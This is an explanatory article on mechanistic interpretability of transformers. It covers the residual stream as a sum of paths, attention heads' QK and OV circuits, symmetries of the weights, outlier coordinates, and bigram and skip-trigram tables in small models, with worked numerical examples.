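# Transformer circuits and the residual stream: how a transformer can be written as a sum of paths, and where that account breaks down

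## What is the residual stream, and why does it let us take a transformer apart?

A transformer is a neural network that processes all the items of a sequence in parallel, and nearly every large language model is one. Each position in the text has its own vector, a list of numbers that starts out representing a single token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it instead of replacing it. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, a running total called the residual stream.

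*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream". The paper came from the AI company Anthropic and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. Because each layer only adds to the stream, researchers can rewrite the model as a sum of parts and study the parts separately, without changing what the model computes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the stream in the same terms.

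### From text to a prediction

The models discussed here are decoder-only. Each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not later ones, and the model predicts the next token at each position. The numbers are for GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Let t_i be the token at position i, written as a column vector with a 1 in that token's slot and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into a vector of d numbers:

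x_i = W_E t_i

In GPT-2 small d is 768; in large models it can reach the tens of thousands. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for the position. Then comes a stack of blocks, twelve in GPT-2 small, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Before either layer uses the stream, layer normalization rescales it:

z = LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, the common variant in newer models, leaves out μ and β and divides by the root mean square instead of σ.

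An attention layer contains several heads, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each head computes a query q_i = W_Q z_i, a key k_j = W_K z_j and a value v_j = W_V z_j, all of a small dimension d_head (64 here). The match between a query and a key fixes how much position i draws on position j:

A_ij = softmax_j (q_i · k_j / √d_head), for j ≤ i

Softmax turns a list of scores s into positive weights that sum to one, by the rule e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k). The head averages the values with these weights and maps the average back up to d dimensions:

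r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j  and  h_i = W_O r_i

W_Q and W_K matter only through the product q_i · k_j, and W_V and W_O only one after the other. Elhage and colleagues therefore merge them in pairs:

W_QK = W_Q^T W_K  and  W_OV = W_O W_V

so that, before the division by √d_head, the score is z_i^T W_QK z_j, and the output is h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV z_j. Both merged matrices are 768 by 768, but neither has a rank above 64. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take.

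The MLP layer works on one position at a time:

m_i = W_out g(W_in z_i)

The function g is nonlinear and acts on each coordinate separately. Each coordinate is a neuron, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per layer. A neuron reads along one direction, given by its row of W_in, and writes along another, given by its column of W_out. Many newer models use gated neurons, which read along two directions and multiply the two results.

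After the last block, the model normalizes the vector one final time. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the vector into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

| Matrix | Size in GPT-2 small | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W_E | 768 × 50,257 | writes the token into the stream |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (per head) | 64 × 768 | read from the stream |
| W_O (per head) | 768 × 64 | writes to the stream |
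| W_in | 3,072 × 768 | reads from the stream |
| W_out | 768 × 3,072 | writes to the stream |
| W_U | 50,257 × 768 | reads the final stream |

"Reading" from the stream means multiplying by a matrix on the way out, and "writing" to it means multiplying by a matrix on the way back in. Bias terms add constants and do not affect this account. The algebra also usually uses x in place of z, which treats the rescaling as a constant. This is an approximation and has its own drawbacks.

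### Why the parts add up

Each block makes two updates at every position, first x_i ← x_i + Σ_h h_i over the heads, then x_i ← x_i + m_i. The first of these may look wrong to anyone who knows the original description of the transformer, in which the layer stacks the results r of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. The two are equal. Cut the large matrix into vertical blocks, one per head, and multiply it out:

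[W_O^1 W_O^2 … W_O^H] [r^1; r^2; …; r^H] = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^H r^H

The first 64 columns multiply only the first 64 entries of the stacked vector, which belong to the first head. The next 64 columns multiply only the second head's entries, and so on. So the heads in a layer run independently, and each adds its own vector to the stream. Implementations use the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones.

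Unrolling the updates from the last layer to the first gives

x_final = embedding + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs)

For GPT-2 small that is a token embedding, a position embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs: 158 vectors. Since W_U is linear, one can apply it to each vector separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits out this way, as a sum with one term per component. (The last normalization gets in the way, because its scale depends on the whole sum.)

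Elhage and colleagues call the stream's structure "deeply linear", but an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects to the phrase. If someone adds a vector v to the stream halfway through the model, every later component reads a different input, and its output changes nonlinearly because of normalization and the neurons. All the later terms of the sum therefore change, whereas if the model were linear in the stream, the final vector would shift by v or by some simple function of v. The note adds that even a network with no skip connections is trivially "linear" in its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest.

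The first point is right, and it limits the method. The sum describes one run of the model exactly, but it does not predict what another run would do. The second point is weaker. A weight of one on an early component means that a later component can read its output directly, whereas in the plain network that output must first pass through everything in between. The note's argument that MLP layers do not write linearly relies on a formula that normalizes the MLP's output. In the design above, normalization comes before the read, and the write is a weighted sum of the columns of W_out.

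The mathematics was not new in 2021, and Elhage and colleagues did not claim it was. They trace the additive design to highway networks and LSTMs, earlier architectures from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, and to ResNets, the image-recognition networks that made it standard. ResNets differ in applying nonlinear functions to the stream itself. They cite *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), published earlier that year, for the idea of splitting a transformer into paths. Dong and colleagues wrote the output of an attention-only network as a sum over paths, where each path either goes through one head in a layer or bypasses that layer. A network with twelve layers of twelve heads has 13^12 paths, about 23 trillion, only one of which bypasses every layer.

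They used the decomposition to prove that, without skip connections and MLP layers, the output collapses towards a rank-one matrix, with the same vector at every position, at a doubly exponential rate in the depth. They suspected that the short paths prevent this collapse in real models. The contribution Elhage and colleagues claimed was using such decompositions to reverse-engineer trained models.

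### Virtual weights and subspaces

Suppose the MLP in layer 3 writes W_out^3 a, where a is its vector of neuron activations. Six layers later another MLP multiplies the stream by W_in^9. Up to the normalization scale, the earlier layer's share of the later layer's input is

W_in^9 W_out^3 a

Elhage and colleagues call the product W_in^9 W_out^3 a matrix of virtual weights. It isn't one of the model's parameters, but it directly connects the two layers. Each entry is the dot product of the direction a layer 3 neuron writes to and the direction a layer 9 neuron reads from. The same construction works for any component that writes to the residual stream and any later component that reads from it, including attention heads.

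Evidence on whether trained models use such long-range links comes from *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), which uses the weights alone to compute how closely every writer aligns with every later reader in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 pairs of neurons have writing and reading directions with a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value, compared with about 14 expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of the most strongly aligned pairs (cosine of 0.5 or more) had a median correlation of 0.31 in absolute value, against 0.03 for random pairs. Among heads, the strongest links spanned a median of five layers, slightly more than the four expected from the layout alone. The heads of layer 0 aligned with those of layers 10 and 11 but not with those of layers 1 to 7. These alignments show which channels the weights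 allow, but they don't measure how much passes along them on a given text.

Many links can share one stream because a vector space has room for separate subspaces. A subspace is the set of all vectors one can build from a few chosen directions. A head's output always lies in a subspace of at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so two heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap, and a later head that reads only one of these gets nothing from the other. Singular values describe more precisely how many dimensions a head uses. Taylor (2024) explains in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* that any real matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values, and the rank is the number that are not zero. A head with a few large singular values and many small ones uses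 even fewer dimensions than its size allows.

Wang searched for subspaces that many heads share and, in six of the models, found a two-dimensional plane in the stream. Deleting it at every layer destroyed 82 to 96% of the model's ability to copy a repeated string of random tokens, while deleting a random plane made almost no difference. The deletion also harmed predictions on ordinary text, so the plane isn't clearly a dedicated channel for copying. In the Pythia models, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8 to 10 nats (the unit of loss, in natural logarithms). A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, so the Pythia models had stopped working. The GPT-2 results, where the loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats, are better evidence that a small subspace carries something copying needs.

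### Are any of the axes special?

In principle, the individual coordinates of the stream have no meaning of their own. Let R be any rotation matrix, so that R^T R is the identity. If we replace every writing matrix W by R W and every reading matrix W by W R^T, the stream x becomes R x everywhere. Each read still gives W R^T R x = W x, so the logits don't change. Interpretability researchers say that the stream has no privileged basis. Neurons do have one, because the function g acts on each of them separately.

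Real models don't match this expectation. *BERT Busters*, a 2021 paper on BERT and its relatives, found that disabling a few coordinates, under 0.0001% of the parameters, badly disrupted the model. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined reports of coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. In a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had such outliers.

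Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then tested possible causes of the outliers. Layer normalization depends slightly on the axes, since it subtracts a mean and scales each coordinate, but a version without that dependence left the outliers in place. They next considered rounding error, but randomly rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, so the symmetry argument holds for the trained network. They also trained models with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. These performed just as well, and the outliers followed the axes in which the layers compute, not those of the stream. That left the training procedure, and they tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the usual optimizer, which scales each parameter's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special.

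Later experiments strengthened the case that Adam is responsible. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that small models trained with plain gradient descent show no privileged basis, and *From Attention to Activation* (2024) removed the outliers by having the optimizer compute its updates in a rotated basis. But Adam can't fully explain the outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes models trained with Adam whose activations stay much smaller because the architecture does the rescaling that outliers would otherwise do. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the largest values to the normalization and MLP weights of one layer, after which the stream carries them forward. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer, but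 the outliers grew back inside that channel.

These findings are compatible if they explain different things. A few very large values seem to be useful to the model, and Adam would explain why they line up with single coordinates instead of spreading over many. So a coordinate of the stream can stand out without being a meaningful unit.

### Bandwidth, and components that erase

Everything that one block passes to the next goes through the stream. Programs that run language models normally store every past token's keys and values to save time. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead recomputed them from saved stream vectors, in six models of up to 4 billion parameters, and got the same text token for token. Keys in sliding-window layers, which see only recent tokens, also need a position index. This result follows from the equations, but it shows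 how little data passes from one block to the next. In one 4-billion-parameter model, a token's stream vector takes 5 kilobytes, while its keys and values across all layers take 136.

Elhage and colleagues make a similar point by counting neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are therefore about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions before that point and about as many after it, connected only through the stream. Token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, but the rest are still far too few for each neuron to have its own. The components would have to share dimensions through superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap a little. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues prefer to follow virtual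 weights between components rather than interpret the stream's contents directly. The count somewhat overstates the demand for dimensions, since a neuron that is near zero on a given token needs no room in the stream for that token.

If space in the residual stream is short, we would expect some components to free it. A vector stays in the stream unless a later component writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Some neurons had writing directions nearly opposite to their reading directions, so they subtract what they detect. Some heads attended mainly to their own position and had a W_OV matrix with large negative eigenvalues. If a matrix M only scales a vector v, so that M v = λ v, the factor λ is an eigenvalue of M. If W_OV has λ = −1 for v and the head attends only to its own position, the head reads v and adds −v, which cancels it.

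Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, observed this in a four-layer model. To measure how much of a head's output b remained in a later stream vector a, they used the ratio a·b / ‖b‖², which is 1 when b is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of the early head's output. When the researchers subtracted the early head's output from what those six heads read as values, the erasure nearly stopped and the ratio stayed at 0.91. The later heads were therefore responding to that specific write. A tally of direct contributions would count effects of the early head that these later heads cancel. The causal test is clean,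 but it covers only one head in one small model.

The evidence for larger models is broader but harder to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the reading and writing directions of neurons in 12 models with gated MLPs. In all 12, neurons in the early-middle layers tended to reinforce what they read, and neurons in the last layers tended to remove it. In GPT-2, whose neurons have no gates, the neurons that remove what they read are mostly in early layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's actual output with the stream it enters, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ten school maths problems. They found nearly the reverse of the pattern in the 12 gated models. After the first few layers, much of the first half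 of the model tended to erase what was already in the stream, and the second half tended to strengthen it.

The two results may not conflict, because one concerns the weights of single neurons and the other concerns the summed output of whole layers, including attention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a gated neuron that usually reinforces its input subtracts it when its gate is slightly negative. The weights alone therefore don't determine the sign of a write. A cosine with the entire stream depends mostly on the stream's largest components. Csordás and colleagues add that if a layer erases one feature while writing a new one, the cosine will reflect only the erasure. Neither study tested these models as Janiak and colleagues did, by removing the early write to see whether the later one disappears, so we still don't know how much of a large model's work goes into clearing space.

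## What does a single attention head compute?

Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. A head with attention pattern A adds the vector h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j to the residual stream at position i. The head computes the weights A_ij and multiplies each source vector x_j by W_OV. Most analysis of heads depends on treating these two operations separately.

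### One matrix for positions, another for vectors

Put the stream vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix x, with d rows and one column per position. The head's output at all positions is then

h(x) = W_OV x A^T

W_OV multiplies from the left, so it applies the same linear map to every column and never mixes columns. A^T multiplies from the right, so it forms weighted sums of whole columns and treats all d coordinates alike. Elhage and colleagues write the same thing as a tensor product:

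h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x

Here the symbol ⊗ just means that A acts across positions while W_OV acts on the vector at each position. Such products combine by the rule (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD. With Id for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the head's three steps (values, average, output) collapse into one:

(Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V) x = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The head can average first or transform first and get the same result. A LessWrong post, *understanding the tensor product formulation in transformer*, works through the indices and notes that the notation fits any product of three matrices, not just attention. A is special, though, because, as Taylor points out, it is the only part of the network that acts across positions.

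The head computes A from the same x:

A = softmax(x^T W_QK x / √d_head + M)

The entry of x^T W_QK x in row i and column j is x_i^T W_QK x_j, the raw score between destination i and source j. Dividing the scores by √d_head keeps them from growing just because the head is larger. The causal mask M is 0 where j ≤ i and minus infinity elsewhere, so when softmax normalizes each row, later positions get a weight of exactly zero.

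W_QK is a bilinear form, which means it takes two vectors and returns a number that is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. It need not be symmetric, so a head can give a high score to a verb attending to a noun and a low score to a noun attending to a verb.

### Where a head looks, and what it moves

Source j contributes A_ij W_OV x_j to destination i. The QK circuit determines the attention weight A_ij, which depends on the destination, and the OV circuit produces the vector W_OV x_j, which depends only on the source. A head can therefore vary only how much of a source's vector each destination receives. For example, it can't send only a noun's gender to one destination and only its grammatical number to another. It also can't add the vector at one destination and subtract it at another, because softmax weights are never negative.

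Even so, there is some evidence that training ties the two circuits together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a stand-in for an attention layer, made of learned features that each travel along their own fixed mix of the layer's attention patterns. Features chosen only by what the stream contained were harder to interpret than features chosen by a method that took into account where the information would go. They also reconstructed the layer no better, and often much worse, except when very few features could be active at once. The researchers concluded that the QK and OV conditions are "likely coupled", though they present this as preliminary work.

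The same experiments cast doubt on the single head as a unit of function. When Jermyn and colleagues forced each feature to pass through one head, the stand-in usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar view by splitting the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The attention pieces typically spanned several heads, and attention scores came from interactions between a query piece and a key piece. For example, one query piece was active on some forms of linking verbs such as "is", and together with a particular key piece it detected "it" followed by such a verb. The algebra divides exactly into heads, but a recognizable behaviour may need several heads, and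 one head may take part in several behaviours.

### Queries, keys and values have no fixed meaning

W_Q and W_K enter the computation only through their product, which leaves a great deal of freedom in each. Take any invertible matrix Λ of size d_head by d_head, meaning one that some other matrix Λ⁻¹ undoes. Replace W_Q by Λ W_Q and W_K by (Λ⁻¹)^T W_K. The product is unchanged:

(Λ W_Q)^T (Λ⁻¹)^T W_K = W_Q^T Λ^T (Λ⁻¹)^T W_K = W_Q^T W_K

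This changes every query and key vector but none of the scores. Likewise, for any invertible N, replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ changes all the values but not the head's output.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that if two attention layers give the same output on every input, one can be turned into the other by changes of this kind and by reordering the heads. The theorem assumes that the merged matrices have the highest rank the head size allows, and that no two heads in a layer share a W_QK. The second assumption is needed because two heads with the same W_QK would always have the same attention pattern, so only the sum of their OV matrices would affect the output.

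*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts 2H·d_head² degrees of freedom in a layer with H heads. For a layer of GPT-2 small, that is 98,304 out of about 2.4 million attention weights, or 4%. This freedom is enough to make some common measurements meaningless. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the angle between two queries, or between two keys, is not a property of the function the model computes. A suitable Λ can make two queries nearly parallel or nearly perpendicular without changing the model's predictions. The dot product of a query with a key stays the same, and so do angles in the residual stream, because Λ does not act there.

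Rotary position encoding, common in newer models, narrows the freedom between W_Q and W_K to a rotation and a rescaling of each pair of coordinates, as Tran, Bui and colleagues prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026). It does not restrict the freedom between W_V and W_O. The choice of factors also matters if training continues. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows that standard optimizers update two equivalent sets of weights in ways that are not equivalent.

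The key and value biases also do less than they appear to. GPT-2 adds a constant vector to every key, which adds the same amount to every score in a row. Softmax gives the same output when all its inputs shift equally, so *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) concludes that the key bias is redundant. The value bias adds the same fixed vector to the head's output at every position, because the attention weights in each row sum to one.

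For these reasons, Elhage and colleagues treat queries, keys and values as intermediate results. McCormick (2025) takes the same view and merges W_Q and W_K into a single "pattern projection".

### Low rank

The rank of a merged matrix can't exceed the head size, which is usually 64 or 128. In GPT-2 small it is 64, so a score is the sum of 64 products. Each product multiplies how far the destination vector points along one direction by how far the source vector points along another. An unrestricted 768 by 768 matrix would have 589,824 free entries, whereas W_Q and W_K together have 98,304. Running a model with the merged matrices would waste a lot of computation, and Elhage and colleagues use them only for analysis.

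Because its matrices have low rank, a head also uses only a small part of the stream. W_K sends at least 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero, so changing a source vector within those dimensions doesn't affect its attention score (ignoring normalization). W_V also discards at least 704 dimensions, but not necessarily the same ones. A head can therefore attend to a token based on one kind of information and copy a different kind from it. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) gives the example of attention to the previous token that uses only a subspace encoding position.

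### Freezing the pattern

The OV side of a head is linear, but the head as a whole is not. The stream appears twice in the scores, which go through an exponential and a division, and once more in the vectors that A averages. Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment that has since become a standard tool:

1. Run the model on a text and record the pattern A of every head.
2. Run it again with the recorded patterns in place of the softmax, so that the QK circuits no longer do anything.

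The second run gives the same output as the first on the same text, but each attention layer is now the linear map x ← x + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) x, with A^h constant. The embedding and unembedding are also linear, so in a model with only attention layers and no normalization, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, and each logit splits exactly into one contribution per token. Normalization and MLP layers break this linearity and need separate treatment.

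### An example by hand

In a small example, the stream has two dimensions and three positions, and the head has size one, so √d_head = 1. The weights are W_Q = [0 1], W_K = [1 0] and W_V = [0 1], so the query and the value are both the second coordinate of the stream vector, and the key is the first. W_O writes the head's result into the first coordinate.

| Position | Stream vector | Query | Key | Value |
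| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 4) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Position 3 has query 1, so its scores for the three sources are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing by the sum gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The average value is

0.665 × 4 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × 1 = 2.75

and the head adds (2.75, 0) to the stream at position 3. Making W_Q five times larger and W_K five times smaller would change the query and key columns of the table and nothing else, which is all that Λ can do in one dimension.

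Now swap the first token for another, so that its stream vector is (0, 6) instead of (2, 4). Its value rises from 4 to 6. With the pattern frozen, the output at position 3 rises to

0.665 × 6 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × 1 = 4.08

But the new token also has a key of 0 instead of 2. If the head recomputes its pattern, the scores are 0, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, and the output is

0.212 × 6 + 0.576 × 0 + 0.212 × 1 = 1.48

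The frozen calculation gives an increase of 1.33 in the output, while actually changing the text lowers the output by 1.27. Both calculations are correct, because the frozen one gives the effect the new token would have if the head's attention weights stayed the same.

### What freezing hides

Calculus shows exactly what the frozen account leaves out. For a small change in a source vector x_j, with j earlier than i, the output at i changes at the rate

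∂h_i/∂x_j = A_ij W_OV + A_ij (W_OV x_j − h_i) (x_i^T W_QK) / √d_head

Freezing keeps the first term and drops the second. The second describes how the change shifts attention towards or away from source j, which moves the output towards or away from what that source supplies. This term is zero when the source supplies what the head already outputs, and tiny when nearly all the attention is on one source, because h_i is then almost equal to W_OV x_j. Elhage and colleagues warn that this can mislead gradient-based methods, because when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, the gradient through its key is small even if the key is the whole reason the head attends there. In the example above, the formula gives −0.33, which has the right sign but is far from the actual −1.27 because the change was not small.

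Freezing also removes the competition between sources. In the example, the weight on the second token rose from 0.245 to 0.576 because the first token's score had fallen, although neither the second token nor its own score had changed. A score alone therefore doesn't determine a weight. Within one row, A_ij / A_ik = e^(s_ij − s_ik), where s is the scaled score, so only differences between the scores of one destination matter. Scores can't be compared across destinations. In the original example, position 2 has query 0, so both its available sources get a score of 0 and a weight of 0.5, while position 3 gives the second token a score of 1 but a weight of only 0.245. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to put different queries on a common scale.

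The main limitation of a frozen pattern is that it does not explain why the head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the model continued with "Sally". An earlier analysis with frozen patterns correctly traced the answer to the first "Sally" but did not explain why the model attended to that word. The paper therefore writes the stream vectors at both positions as sums of features, which are directions that stand for recognizable properties, and expands x_i^T W_QK x_j. Because this form is bilinear, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and for the parts of the vectors that the features do not capture.

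The relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally shift their attention to compensate for the loss, which freezing prevents.

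Kamath and colleagues' method explains attention scores, but not the attention pattern that softmax produces from them. The data include the pairs of features that lower the scores of competing positions, but the researchers still had to find the important pairs by hand.

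## What can a transformer with no layers, or only one, predict?

In a very small attention-only transformer, multiplying the weight matrices together gives tables that list how each token affects each logit. A model with no layers has one such table, and a model with one attention layer has that table plus two for each head.

### No layers: bigrams

A zero-layer model embeds the present token and immediately unembeds it:

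T = W_U W_E

The entry of T in row b and column a is the logit of token b when the current token is a. Nothing moves between positions, so the model can learn only bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. The ideal entry is log P(b | a), the log probability that b follows a. Adding a constant to a whole column doesn't change the predictions, because softmax cancels it.

The model can't reproduce the bigram table exactly. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, T has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 768, and the two matrices that produce it hold only 77 million numbers. Training therefore finds a compressed version of the table. Elhage and colleagues compare this to early word embeddings, many of which amount to factorizing a log-likelihood matrix.

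The same product appears in every deeper transformer as the direct path, the route from embedding to unembedding that skips all the layers. The direct path still affects only bigram statistics, but other parts of the model now predict some of these too, so it only has to supply the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that it often helps predict pairs that no general grammatical rule would, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

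### When the embedding and unembedding are the same matrix

Many models use one matrix for both jobs, a practice called weight tying. Setting W_U = W_E^T turns the direct path into W_E^T W_E, whose entry for tokens a and b is the dot product e_a · e_b of their embeddings. A dot product doesn't depend on order, so "Obama" after "Barack" gets exactly the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama". Each token also gives itself the logit ‖e_a‖², which is never negative, so the direct path tends to favour repeating the present token. (The final normalization, ignored here, changes these values somewhat.)

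In a tied zero-layer model, the logit for b after a equals the logit for a after b, but the probabilities can differ because softmax divides the exponentiated logits for each current token a by their own total, Z_a. The probabilities still satisfy Z_a P(b | a) = e^(e_a · e_b) = Z_b P(a | b). If such a model generated a long text, each token's frequency would be proportional to its Z, and every pair of adjacent tokens would appear equally often in both orders, which isn't true of English.

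Some models still tie the embedding and unembedding matrices because it saves parameters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the two matrices hold 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but only 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The matrices are tied in GPT-2 and in Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, but not in Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied.

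When the embedding and unembedding matrices are untied, training makes them very different. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's embedding and unembedding are then largely orthogonal, so the direct path hardly favours repetition. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, fitting a linear map between each pair of matrices before measuring their similarity. The tied matrix had a mean cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's unembedding and 0.53 with its embedding. A tied matrix therefore resembles an unembedding more than an embedding, apparently because the output side receives much larger gradients early in training. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia gave the same ordering.

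### Where deeper models keep their bigrams

A deeper model isn't limited to a symmetric bigram table, since its first MLP layer can turn the current token's vector into a prediction of the next token. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found that much of this conversion happens in that layer. They searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for small sets of parameters that reproduce bigram predictions when all other parameters except the embeddings and normalization are set to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough whatever the model's size, and the first MLP layer held more of them than any other layer. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings gave log-probabilities that correlated at 0.96 with those of a true bigram model.

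The same search found subnetworks in untrained models, though with lower correlations, so their existence alone proves little. Removing the subnetwork from a trained model badly damaged its predictions, which is stronger evidence. In both families, the first layer also rotated the stream sharply away from the current token's embedding and towards the final prediction. Pythia models don't share weights between the embedding and unembedding, so weight tying can't be the only reason for this rotation.

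Bigrams are the simplest case of n-gram statistics, which predict a token from the n − 1 tokens before it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews extensive evidence that transformers' predictions correlate strongly with n-gram probabilities, especially early in training. *The COUNT* (2026) describes a method that supplies these statistics from outside the network. It looks up the recent tokens in a precomputed table, turns their most frequent continuations into a vector, and adds it to the token embedding before the first block.

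### One layer: skip-trigrams

With one attention layer, the model is a product of three factors:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying out gives one term for each route from input to output:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

This step is called path expansion. For the logit of token c at position i, it gives

logit_i(c) = D(c, t_i) + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij O^h(c, t_j)

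where D = W_U W_E is the direct path and O^h = W_U W_OV^h W_E is the head's OV circuit, extended to tokens. The attention weights come from another table, W_E^T W_QK^h W_E, which gives the score between every possible destination token and every possible source token.

Elhage and colleagues read each head's two tables together as a list of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C". The QK table shows how strongly the present token B attends to an earlier token A, and the OV table shows how attending to A changes the logit of C. Their models added position information only to queries and keys, so it affects where a head attends but not what it writes. A few heads were mainly positional, such as one that attended to the present or previous token.

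Searching the tables of models with 12 heads of size 64 for large entries, they found that most heads devote much of their capacity to copying. Attending to a token raises the logit of that same token, and the heads attend mostly to tokens that could plausibly come next. By a test based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. Some of the patterns reflect file formats or the way the tokenizer splits words:

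| Earlier token | Present token | Next token made likelier | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `lambda` | `$\` | `lambda` | a symbol in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| `nbsp` | `>&` | `nbsp` | the code for a non-breaking space in HTML |
| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" | a name that splits when no space precedes it |
| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" | the Knesset, Israel's parliament |

The "Ralph" pattern occurs because tokenizers usually store a word together with the space before it. At the start of a paragraph, no space comes before the name, so the tokenizer splits a less common one into pieces, and the head uses an earlier, unsplit copy to predict the rest.

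With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads has two tables per head and one for the direct path, which makes 25 tables and over 60 billion entries. The model has far fewer weights than that. For a head of size 64, about 6.4 million numbers determine the OV table, so its entries can't all vary independently.

### Keep in bay, at mind

Even a head of unlimited rank couldn't represent every set of skip-trigrams, because no factor in its contribution depends on all three tokens. Its contribution to "A … B C" is the product of the attention weight, which depends on A and B, and the OV entry, which depends on A and C.

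Suppose a head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Let "in" put a weight of 0.5 on "keep" and "at" a weight of 0.4, and let the OV entries from "keep" be 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

| Present token | "mind" | "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "in" | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
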